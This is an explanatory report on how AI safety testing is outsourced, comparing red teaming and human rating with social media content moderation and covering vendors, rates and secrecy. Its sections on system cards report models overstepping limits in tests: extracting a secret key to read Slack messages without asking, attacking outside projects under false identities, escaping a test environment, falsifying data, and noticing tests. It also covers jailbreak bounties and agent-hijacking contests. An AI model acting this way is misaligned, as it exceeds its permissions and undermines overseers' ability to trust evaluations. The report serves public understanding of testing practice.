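# Who Tests AI Models for Safety, and How Outsourcing Shapes What Is Learned

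## What safety testing is and how it came to be outsourced

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of large AI models test them to find out whether they behave dangerously or break the developer's rules. This safety testing checks, for example, whether a public chatbot will write threats on request or give out a stranger's bank details. It starts before a model's release and continues while people use it. Developers leave much of the work to people they do not employ: self-employed workers who pick up tasks on a website, the staff of outsourcing firms, hired specialists, and organisations whose main business is evaluating AI. Social media companies had similarly outsourced the policing of users' posts to contractors years earlier, and researchers know much more about the results of that outsourcing than about outsourced AI testing.

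### Red teaming, evaluation and human rating

Red teaming means trying, with permission, to make a model do something it should not, so that the developer can fix the weakness. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to American military simulations during the Cold War, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home team. Security professionals borrowed the term for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. A harmless version is the online game Gandalf, in which the player tries to talk a system into revealing a secret password. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) chose the game as a warm-up exercise for a research workshop.

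*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) breaks the usual chatbot red-teaming exercise into four steps. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, and invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour. Analysts then use the evidence to correct the model and test later ones. In practice, participants mostly type prompts and read the replies. The same work criticises this as too narrow, because red teams in other fields also look for weaknesses in the organisation that built the system.

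An evaluation is a repeatable test. For example, a tester might give a model the same two hundred school arithmetic problems after every update and compare the scores to see whether it has got better or worse. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses the word for structured procedures that generate evidence about a system's properties. A red-teamer, by contrast, can change approach in the middle of a conversation when something looks promising. However, CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) treats the line between red teaming and measuring a model's capabilities as unclear. When analysts save the prompts that worked and run them against the next model, for example, they turn the results of red teaming into an evaluation.

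In human rating, a person reads a model's output and judges it against instructions. The rater might pick which of two pancake recipes is easier to follow, or mark whether a reply contains medical advice. Developers use these judgements to score models and to train software to make the same judgements.

### Whom the tester answers to

Testing also differs by the tester's relation to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common way to report faults in AI systems, distinguishes three kinds of testing. The developer does first-party testing in-house and contracts out second-party testing, while independent people carry out third-party testing. For example, an OpenAI engineer who attacks an OpenAI model is a first party, a firm that OpenAI pays to attack it is a second party, and an academic who examines it without OpenAI's money or instructions is a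 third party.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines a third party more broadly, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which can include an employee from another department. "Third-party tested" can therefore mean little to a reader who doesn't know who paid for the testing and who chose the tester.

Even a tester who takes no money from a developer needs access to its models, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets that access and in what form. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) observes that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer has agreed to them or has commissioned and paid for them, and that the developer controls the terms either way. In September 2026, Anthropic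 and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. These evaluators would be called third parties, but they would see roughly what the developer's own testers see and would stay only as long as the developer allowed.

Outsourced testing usually means second-party testing, in which the developer chooses the tester, pays for the work and decides what to do with the results.

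### How social media companies organised moderation

Content moderation means reviewing what users post on a platform and removing what breaks its rules. Two 2019 books made the labour behind online services a subject of research. *Behind the Screen*, by the information scholar Sarah Roberts, is about moderators, and *Ghost Work*, by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, is about the scattered workers who do small paid tasks behind apparently automatic services. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) draw on both books to observe that people tend to overlook the human labour in AI systems. They also cite *Ghost Work* for the point that when a company splits work into small pieces for a workforce spread around the world, outsiders find it harder to trace who did what, and the workers find it harder to claim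 the protection of labour law.

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's business school, gives the fullest account of how a single company, Facebook, outsourced content moderation. In about 2009 Facebook's moderation team was twelve people working in its own offices from one page of rules. Dave Willner, one of the twelve, recalled that they were there to delete "things like Hitler and naked people". By 2010 users' complaints were arriving faster than the team could read them, and Facebook turned to outside firms. Willner remembers little debate about the decision and describes the motives as cost and flexibility. Facebook had about 1,000 moderators in 2013 and 15,000 by 2020, the overwhelming majority of them employed by contractors.

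In the arrangement Barrett found in 2020, more than a hundred people at Facebook wrote and revised the moderation rules. Monika Bickert, the vice president in charge, wanted them to leave moderators as little discretion as possible, since only specific rules would work across billions of posts a day. Outsourcing firms such as Accenture, Genpact and the Irish company CPL Resources hired the moderators and ran more than 20 sites, with major hubs in India, Ireland and the Philippines. Moderators opened items that users or software had flagged and clicked "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing". Clicking "disturbing" put a warning over the post.

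Christopher Gray, who moderated for CPL in Dublin from 2017, said moderators were expected to handle each item in 30 to 60 seconds, or 600 to 800 items in a shift. Facebook said its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged moderators to take the time they needed.

Auditors from the moderators' own outsourcing firm also scored them on accuracy by re-judging their decisions. Facebook generally set its sites a goal of 98%. A correct deletion still counted as an error if the moderator had picked the wrong reason from a long menu. Christopher Gray and a colleague told Barrett that they lost their jobs when their scores slipped to the mid-90s. But moderators could dispute the auditors' marks, and Clifford Jeudy, who worked at a site in Florida, estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. If that is close to typical, the score measured agreement with a particular auditor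 at least as much as good judgement. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had conceded in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case out of ten, well above the 2% error rate that the target allowed. Barrett calculated that this would mean 300,000 mistakes a day across three million reviewed posts.

Valera Zaicev, a CPL moderator interviewed by Barrett, handled Russian-language material and spent the first year inside Facebook's Dublin building, with a target of 60 to 80 items a day and Facebook's own specialists on hand. CPL then moved Zaicev to its own building two miles away, where the target was 350 items a day and, by Zaicev's account, the supervisors knew no more than the moderators. Zaicev said the quality of decisions fell. This is one person's memory, and the workload and the available help changed together, so we can't tell which caused the decline. Still,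 it suggests that the distance between a contractor's staff and the client's staff matters even when the contractor stays the same.

### Barrett's proposal and the companies' reasons

Barrett wanted Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to stop outsourcing moderation and gradually hire moderators as employees with proper salaries and benefits, starting with the existing outsourced workforce. Facebook would double its number of moderators to 30,000, so that they had more time for hard decisions and could rotate away from the worst material. Each company would also appoint a senior official to oversee moderation. Barrett argued that outsourced sites tended to provide poorer care and a more chaotic setting for making decisions, but did not claim that outsourcing by itself causes the psychological injuries common among moderators, which employees could also suffer.

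Some of Facebook's reasons for keeping the arrangement were good. Arun Chandra, the vice president responsible for it, told Barrett that large companies routinely outsource work outside their core expertise, as most do with back-office finance. Contractors could find speakers of dozens of languages and keep moderation going around the clock. They could also reassign staff quickly, as they did when political turmoil in Hong Kong and Iran brought a surge of reports.

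Barrett replied that Facebook could cover the languages and time zones by employing moderators around the world itself, which it could afford with $18.5 billion in annual profit. This answers the point about coverage better than the one about speed, because a company that employs its moderators cannot expand and shrink the workforce so easily. Facebook's own conduct suggests that moderation is part of its core business. When the pandemic closed the contractors' sites in March 2020, Zuckerberg gave the most sensitive material, such as posts about suicide and child exploitation, to full-time employees. Roberts, whom Barrett interviewed, saw a further motive for outsourcing and called it "a way to achieve plausible deniability", since the company gives a vital job to people who are not technically its staff.

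The evidence behind the proposal has gaps. Facebook refused to let Barrett visit a site and would not say what share of its moderators it outsourced, so the report relies on former moderators, several of whom were suing or thinking of suing. The claim that directly employed moderators would make better decisions rests on testimony like Zaicev's, not on a comparison of error rates. Barrett later repeated the proposal in *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House*, which also discloses an affidavit filed at the request of the plaintiffs' lawyers in a Kenyan lawsuit against Facebook.

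Barrett approved of one kind of outsourcing, and this may be the most useful part of the report for AI testing. Facebook also paid more than 60 outside organisations, made up of news agencies and specialist fact-checkers with reputations of their own, to check whether posts were true. The head of PolitiFact, one of these organisations, said that Facebook had no say in which posts it picked or how it rated them. Its reporters spent a day or two on each check. This was still second-party work, because Facebook paid by the piece and kept the terms confidential, but the contractor kept control of its judgement. A developer that hires an evaluation organisation can end up with something like the fact-checking contract or the moderation contract, depending on what it writes into the agreement.

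### OpenAI and Sama

The content moderation model reached AI development through a firm that already supplied Facebook with moderators. Perrigo (2023) reported this for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four workers.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because it had learned from vast amounts of internet text. To build a separate program that could detect such remarks, OpenAI needed examples labelled by people. In late 2021 it signed three contracts, together worth about $200,000, with Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Starting that November, it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, which around three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled in separate teams for sexual abuse,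 hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that this work contributed to a detector built into ChatGPT and helped remove toxic material from its models' training data.

These workers judged passages of text, many of which seemed to come from the internet. That is a moderator's job and not, strictly speaking, testing, but human rating requires the same skill. The contract was also arranged in a familiar way. The client defined the categories, a firm hired the staff, and the workers earned commission for accuracy and speed.

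Perrigo and the companies disagree about how hard the work was and what it paid:

| | Workers and documents, as Perrigo reports them | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | about $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

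Workers had two to four minutes per passage by their own numbers, or nearly eight by Sama's, and a passage could run from 100 words to well over 1,000. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Chandra had similarly told Barrett that Facebook did not direct its contractors' daily activities.

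Perrigo also found that one labeller had written to OpenAI's researchers to ask whether a story in which a character's consent to sex was ambiguous counted as sexual violence. The document containing her question records no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The relationship ended over a different job. In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. The company said OpenAI had added instructions referring to illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama ended the pilot as soon as its East African team raised concerns. OpenAI called the matter a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama employees told Perrigo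 that managers had blamed the cancellation on an exposé of the company's moderation work for Facebook, which TIME had published that month. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects and some lost their jobs. By January 2023 Sama had decided to leave content moderation. Cognizant, which ran moderation sites for Facebook in Florida and Arizona, had announced its own exit in 2019, so a client that relies on such a firm risks losing it.

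### Is red teaming repeating the history of moderation?

Gillespie, Shaw, Mary Gray and Jina Suh, all of Microsoft Research, think that AI red teaming is in danger of repeating the history of content moderation. They note that red teams look for graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, terrorism, self-harm and child abuse, which is nearly the list that platforms drew up for their moderators. Platforms learned that they needed moderators from user complaints and press coverage, and the same pressures have driven developers to red teaming. Platforms first gave the job to their own engineers, who often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced because they seldom faced them themselves. Gillespie and colleagues think developers began the same way, with small internal teams working out privately what counts as harm.

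Gillespie and colleagues also compare red teaming to content moderation in its use of outside contractors. They see developers following a Silicon Valley habit by shifting red teaming from employees to data vendors, companies that sell human-made prompts and ratings, often from overseas. Their main example is an early Anthropic study that had several hundred crowdworkers provoke a chatbot. They expect workers to have less protection and job security and few routes to better work, as with earlier outsourcing. They also worry that secrecy will hide the work from the public until it becomes a scandal, as happened with moderation.

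The essay offers observations from its authors' earlier research on related kinds of work. They say that it is not an empirical study, and they had no new data or inside information from Microsoft. They describe red teaming as unsettled, with employees, volunteers, security firms and vendors all doing some of it. Some of these arrangements are very different from a moderation site. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, for example, more than 2,000 volunteers took turns attacking leading models. There was also little research for the essay to draw on. Zhang and colleagues, who include Roberts and Mary Gray as well as red-teaming leads from OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote in 2024 that few if any scholars in their field had investigated red teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice from view. That has begun to change. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable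 Evaluation* (2026) describes a workshop that Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues organised on how to expand red teaming while protecting the people who do it.

Later events give the essay some support. Kalkar and colleagues report that after the promises of September 2026, Anthropic partnered with Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture is one of the firms that Barrett found running Facebook's moderation sites. The same companies are therefore competing for both kinds of business, though they may not organise them alike. A team of evaluation specialists may have little in common with a team of moderators except their employer.

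Red-teaming differs most from content moderation in the work itself. Moderators decide which rule, if any, someone else's post breaks, while red-teamers have to think up the harm themselves. Gillespie and colleagues describe the job as playing, say, a harasser or a trafficker, inventing a way that person might get round the model's safeguards, and then judging the model's response. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, likewise stress that red-teamers interact with the model and play malicious actors in ordinary language, a kind of testing that earlier technologies did not require. Gillespie and colleagues call the necessary talent an "antagonistic imagination", and they expect it to bring psychological strains that moderators do not face.

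It also changes what a developer can buy. Facebook could outsource moderation because its written rules were specific enough to remove most of the discretion, and an auditor could check any decision against them. Human rating fits that pattern, and the Sama contract copied it almost unchanged. In red teaming, only the last step, judging the model's reply, fits it. An auditor can't mark a red-teamer down for missing an attack that nobody thought of, and the more exactly a developer specifies the attacks it wants, the more it spends on testing for dangers it had already thought of.

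## Choosing who tests

To learn about dangers it hasn't thought of, a developer needs testers who know things its own staff don't. It also needs testers who understand the model well enough to test it properly, and few have both kinds of knowledge. The table compares the groups that developers use. Its last column is partly inference, because nobody appears to have given the same model to all of these groups and compared what they found.

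| Testers | Usual job | Access | Payment | Tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's employees | Testing every version as it develops | Nearly everything, including internal records | Salary | Dangers the whole team overlooks |
| Individual experts | Judging dangers in their own field | Early versions, for some hours or days | Hourly fee | Anything outside their field |
| Gig workers from data vendors | Writing prompts, provoking failures and rating replies in bulk | One task at a time | Hourly or per task | Faults that take time or context to notice |
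| Staff of outsourcing firms | Applying written rules to large volumes of text | The rules and a queue of items | A wage from the firm | Harms the rules leave out |
| Evaluation organisations | Looking for dangerous abilities and deception | A nearly finished model, often for days | Contracts, grants or free access | Problems that take longer to find |
| Government institutes | Looking for threats to national security | Much the same | Public money | Everyday harms outside their remit |
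| Volunteers and bounty hunters | Breaking a particular safeguard, or trying anything | The public product or a special test version | Nothing, or prizes | Slow work that earns no prize |

### Employees

A company's employees can test a model on material that the company would not show outsiders. OpenAI describes such a test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how it tested the model before releasing it in September 2026. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra continue each one from the same point. An outside tester would have struggled to invent that many tasks so close to real office work. A monitoring model then looked for misbehaviour and raised 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one simulated task, a user wanted to know why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted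 a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

Employees also share a workplace and many of its assumptions, and developers' published policies do little to correct for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' policies for finding and controlling catastrophic risks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red teaming, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The scores are for written commitments, and a company may well do more testing than it has promised.

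### Individual experts

OpenAI made the best-known early use of individual experts. Starting in August 2022, it recruited more than 50 outsiders to try early versions of GPT-4, the model it released the following March. They came from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI needed them because an employee who never studied chemistry can't tell whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work.

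Several of these experts told the Financial Times in 2023 that they had spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of them were paid about $100 an hour. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model then found a place able to make a compound that might serve as a chemical weapon. White's test was valuable because it examined what someone might build with the chatbot OpenAI had supplied, rather than the chatbot alone.

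OpenAI acknowledged that its group of experts was weighted towards English-speaking, Western countries. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* also notes OpenAI's remark at the time that some of what people called red teaming might be better described as stress-testing.

In September 2023 OpenAI replaced this one-off recruitment with a standing Red Teaming Network. Anyone could apply, and members might work as little as five to ten hours a year. By 2026 developers were also drawing on experts' knowledge through ready-made tests. For Astra, OpenAI used 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which had virologists write and review them. When SecureBio tried its questions on 36 virologists, they averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored 55.8%. Experts put a lot of time into such a test once, and developers can then run it on every new model, but no expert is there to follow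 up a surprising answer as White did.

### Gig workers from data vendors

Data vendors now sell expert labour on a much larger scale than OpenAI's 50 recruits. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that investors had doubled their valuation of Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, in about a year. Brendan Foody, one of its two chief executives, put its annualised revenue above $2 billion in June 2026. The company advertises a network of more than 5 million experts, but far fewer work at any one time. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

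Its main rivals are Surge AI and Scale AI. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion the year before and Scale about $870 million. Most of the vendors' business is training data, and none of these figures separates out safety testing.

Vendors often ask workers to make a model fail, which is close to red teaming. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes people who write "stumpers", requests that a model can't yet handle. One retail specialist had to write requests for stock-management dashboards that would defeat the models. Managers cut the time for each task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. The specialist switched off the software that monitored her screen and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request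 so that they would fail, so the client got a chatbot's suggestions instead of the human ingenuity it was paying for. Her stumpers were for training rather than safety, but a red-teamer with the same time limits would be tempted to do the same.

Gig workers also see little of the system they are testing. Most of the workers in the feature didn't know whose model they were testing, and a project could disappear two days after a worker joined. These testers can report that a reply looks wrong, but can't easily tell whether the fault is new or whether it matters.

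In return, a developer gets people it wouldn't otherwise employ. The vendors in 凤凰网's feature were recruiting cooks, archivists, police captains and private detectives. A detective who knows how stalkers find their victims might ask a model questions that wouldn't occur to a software engineer. Scale claims more than 700,000 graduates, and Surge advertises lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court. These are the companies' own claims, and a client still has to find out which of those people will do its work.

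The same vendor often serves several competing developers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mercor lost Meta's business because of a data breach in spring 2026. When Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. A developer can lose its testers for reasons unrelated to their work, as OpenAI had found with Sama.

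### Staff of outsourcing firms

An outsourcing firm can supply a supervised team that works at the same site every day. Such a team suits human rating in many languages. A developer whose staff speak only English can't check on its own whether its model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili.

There is little direct evidence on how well such firms test current models. The nearest well-documented case is still Sama's work for OpenAI, where a labeller's question about an ambiguous story exposed a gap in the categories. Staff in that position may see a new kind of harm but be able to report it only as one of the old kinds.

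### Evaluation organisations and government institutes

Evaluation organisations provide specialists who approach a model with suspicion, for a fee or sometimes for free. METR looks mainly at how much a model can do without human help, and Apollo Research at whether it deceives people. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it does accept free access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government and is publicly funded. It can also consult security officials about what criminals and hostile states are trying to do.

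The tests of Astra show how much a second team can add. OpenAI had given Astra hacking exercises that were almost impossible to solve, and had planted another target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. On the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

AISI instead simulated a hard hacking exercise and tempted Astra with internet access that seemed to be switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs. Its attacks included writing malicious code for outside software projects and inventing identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it went out of bounds in 2 of 500 runs.

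The exercise was simulated, and Astra often considered that it might be in its reasoning, the notes a model writes before it acts. AISI couldn't tell how much this affected the model's behaviour, so we can't infer from its figures how often Astra would attack real projects. But the figures show that OpenAI's result of zero depended on the temptation OpenAI had chosen.

Outside evaluators are usually short of time. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time, the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

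AISI couldn't complete its tests of whether Astra could hide misbehaviour from a monitor while working as an agent. It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long hacking tasks, whereas OpenAI's employees could read the full reasoning. An outsider's terms of access therefore limit what it can find, and its contract may limit what it can publish.

### Volunteers and bounty hunters

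The largest public experiment with volunteers took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Visitors each spent 50 minutes at a laptop trying to make models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, fail at 21 challenges. The challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number and getting the model to invent a law. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. If each participant took one turn, they tested for about 1,900 hours in total, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year.

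In fifty minutes, a tester can find a trick that works but can rarely learn how a model fails. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, finds such events useful for teaching people how to live with AI and its failures. But it criticises the events for inviting the public to judge systems only after companies have built them.

Organisers soon began offering money. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 hackers tested OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which paid cash for reports that showed its documentation needed correcting. The company Gray Swan holds online contests in which people compete to hijack AI agents, for instance by hiding instructions in web pages the agents will read. Gray Swan picked 1,810 successful or promising attacks from its 2026 contests and ran them against Astra, so the contestants supplied test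 material, much as the virologists did. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's bounties for breaking a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers show both the strength and the weakness of paying by results. The company first invited outside testers to find a single method that would make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. According to its 2025 account, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying and nobody succeeded. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through every level. The company paid them $55,000 in all, or about $15 per hour worked by all participants.

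The second safeguard differed from the first, so we can't attribute the breakthrough to the larger crowd alone. Still, a developer that had stopped after 3,000 hours would have overestimated its defence. The hourly cost was low because volunteers did the work, but they would be unlikely to read two thousand dull replies about dosage without pay.

### Which outside testers the developers name

Astra's system card names AISI, Apollo and Gray Swan and includes each group's findings and their limits. It also credits SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, with helping to build tests of biological knowledge. But in its summary, OpenAI refers to "internal and external jailbreak testing", meaning attempts to get past the model's refusals, without naming the external testers. For another biology test, OpenAI compared the model with 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory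 experience. In describing that test, it doesn't say who recruited the scientists or how much they were paid.

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 follow a similar pattern. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic names METR, whose testing supported the company's view that the model remained well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research. In the card for Claude Opus 5, it names AISI as the tester of the model's hacking abilities. But when an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, Anthropic in its summary attributed the discovery to "a partner".

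When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it listed AISI, Apollo and two companies, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among the model's outside assessors. In its 2025 documentation for Llama 4, Meta credited an unnamed team of experts with checking the model for risks to children.

In these documents, developers mostly name organisations whose reputation makes a result more credible, and mostly leave out whoever supplied the labour. They may have good reason to leave vendors out, since a named vendor becomes a target for rivals and hackers. But readers who don't know who did the testing can't judge whether the testers were qualified or had a stake in the result.

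This matters particularly in uplift trials, which measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Typically, one group uses the model, another uses only the internet, and experts grade both groups' plans. Anthropic lists two such trials in one of its 2026 cards, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario.

The choice of participants can affect the result. Meta used 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them novices, to test whether Llama 3 made people better at hacking. In early 2025, Anthropic ran two trials of whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people plan a biological weapon, one with its employees and one with people supplied by Sepal AI, a data vendor. The employees averaged 27% without the model and 57% with it, and Sepal's participants averaged 24% and 50%. The two groups improved by similar amounts, although an AI company's staff might be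 expected to get much more out of a chatbot than outsiders would. However, the groups were small, the margins of error were as large as 21 points, and neither group had the motive of a real terrorist.

### What $100,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $100,000 for testers' fees. Except for the top rate, the red teaming rates below are the median hourly rates offered by data vendors for work open to US residents on 4 December 2026. They come from *The AI Training Rate Card* by AITraining.jobs, a site that collects the vendors' job adverts. The top rate, for civil rights lawyers, comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

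| Testers | Hourly rate | Hours for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sama's labellers in Kenya, 2021–22 | $12.50, paid to the firm | 8,000 |
| Red-teamers through Mercor | $50 | 2,000 |
| Red-teamers through Alignerr | $63 | 1,590 |
| Red-teamers, median of all vendors | $90 | 1,110 |
| OpenAI's experts for GPT-4, 2022–23 | about $100 | 1,000 |
| Red-teamers through AfterQuery | $150 | 670 |
| Specialists in law, medicine and finance through Surge | $300 | 330 |
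| Civil rights lawyers | $400 | 250 |

The last two rows are rates for training and grading models, and the same people may charge different rates for red teaming. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) similarly puts expert rates at $150 an hour "and beyond". An employee who costs the company a round $400,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work would provide 500 hours for $100,000. Evaluation organisations and institutes don't fit into the table because they lack access most. For example, a developer could have given Apollo a fourth day with Astra without paying it anything.

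Sama's rate, as Perrigo reported it, is what OpenAI paid the firm. The vendors' rates are what they offer workers, and clients pay more than that. Mercor pays workers at least $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year, which is 73% of its annualised revenue of at least $2 billion. This ratio is rough because both figures are minimums and they date from different months. If it holds for red teaming, a tester who earns $50 an hour costs the client about $68.

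Someone also has to review what the testers submit. If a reviewer paid $90 an hour needs fifteen minutes to check each hour of testing, the cost per hour of testing rises by another $22.50. The $100,000 then buys about 1,100 hours of testing through Mercor instead of 2,000.

The quality of the testers could matter more than any of this. A lawyer at $400 an hour costs eight times as much as Mercor's median red-teamer. That is worth the money if the test depends on knowing whether a model's legal advice would get someone evicted, but the extra $350 an hour is wasted if the developer wants to know whether ordinary users can get its chatbot to insult them. Pay also varies by vendor. According to AITraining.jobs, the best-paying vendor in a typical category advertises more than four times as much as the worst for the same kind of work, though nobody has published evidence that its testers find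 proportionally more problems.

### Familiarity and fresh eyes

How severe a danger is and how many people could recognise it are a better guide to hiring testers than hourly rates. Few people can spot a workable route to a biological weapon, so a developer should pay for those few and give them time. For cruel or bigoted replies, which many people can recognise, it makes sense to hire more testers for fewer hours each, and to draw them from different countries and walks of life because people differ in what they notice.

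Independence and fresh eyes are separate qualities, although outsiders often bring both. An academic who has studied one company's models for years may take no money from the company and still share its assumptions about what could go wrong. A gig worker on her first day has fresh eyes but depends on the client for her next task. Familiarity with a company's models can also help an evaluator. Apollo compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5, an older model, because Apollo had never been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. An evaluator with continuous access could have made the better comparison, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

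A developer preparing a health chatbot might therefore hire doctors for 150 hours and a varied group of gig workers for 800. The doctors would earn $27,000 at $180 an hour, the median rate that the vendor Handshake AI advertises for medical work, and the gig workers would earn $40,000 at $50 an hour. At Mercor's ratio, the vendors would take about $25,000 more, leaving about $8,000 of the original $100,000 to pay for checking 950 hours of work. The developer's own staff would do most of the checking. They know the system best and are the most likely to dismiss a strange report as something they have seen before.

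## Setting the terms of secrecy

Doctors who test a health chatbot before its release see information that a rival might want to copy and a criminal might want to misuse, so developers write secrecy into testers' contracts. Developers have four kinds of information to protect, and each stays sensitive for a different length of time.

| Information | What could happen if it got out | How long it stays sensitive |
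|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | A rival learns what is coming, or someone steals a version without safeguards | Until release, or longer for versions the developer never releases |
| Details of attacks | Other people copy a prompt that got past the safeguards | Until the developer fixes the weakness, and longer if other companies' models share it |
| Trade secrets | Rivals copy the way a company trains and tests its models | Months or years |
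| Users' private data | Strangers learn what someone told a chatbot | Indefinitely |

A contract can also hide things that aren't in the table, such as the testers' pay, how long they had for a test, or the fact that a model failed. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice about insulin in 12 of 100 conversations, publishing that number would embarrass the developer but wouldn't help anyone attack the chatbot.

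### Non-disclosure agreements and hidden clients

Secrecy terms are usually set out in a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person to reveal what they learn on a job. Content moderators signed them too. For *The Trauma Floor*, a 2019 investigation in The Verge, Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former Cognizant employees in Phoenix who had promised not to discuss their work for Facebook, or even to confirm that Facebook was a client. The agreements had legitimate uses, since they made it harder for angry users to track down whoever had deleted their posts and stopped moderators from repeating what they had read about users. But they also discouraged moderators from telling their families what was upsetting them, and shielded both companies from criticism of the working conditions.

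The danger to moderators was real, but silence did little to protect them from it. In 2017 The Guardian reported that Facebook, the client, had revealed moderators' profiles to people in suspected terrorist groups through a fault in its own software, even though the moderators had kept their promises of secrecy.

AI developers ask for similar promises. OpenAI told applicants to its Red Teaming Network that projects would often come under NDAs or stay confidential indefinitely. Data vendors also give projects code names and withhold the client's identity, as they did from most of the workers in 凤凰网's feature. Outsiders know little about the vendors either. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gives OpenAI a zero for disclosing where it gets new human-made data and what instructions it gives the people who make it. That part of the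 index covers data for building models, not safety testing, but the same vendors sell both.

Hiding the client makes sense in some tests, because a rater who doesn't know which company's model produced each of two replies can't favour the company she likes. In red teaming, secrecy has a smaller benefit and greater drawbacks. A red-teamer who doesn't know who the developer is can't check replies against its published rules. If she finds that the unnamed chatbot gives out private home addresses, she can tell the vendor, but she can't find out whether the developer heard about it.

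Hiding the client doesn't always work, either. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog relaying Business Insider's investigation of Scale AI, reports that contractors sometimes identified the client by asking the chatbot.

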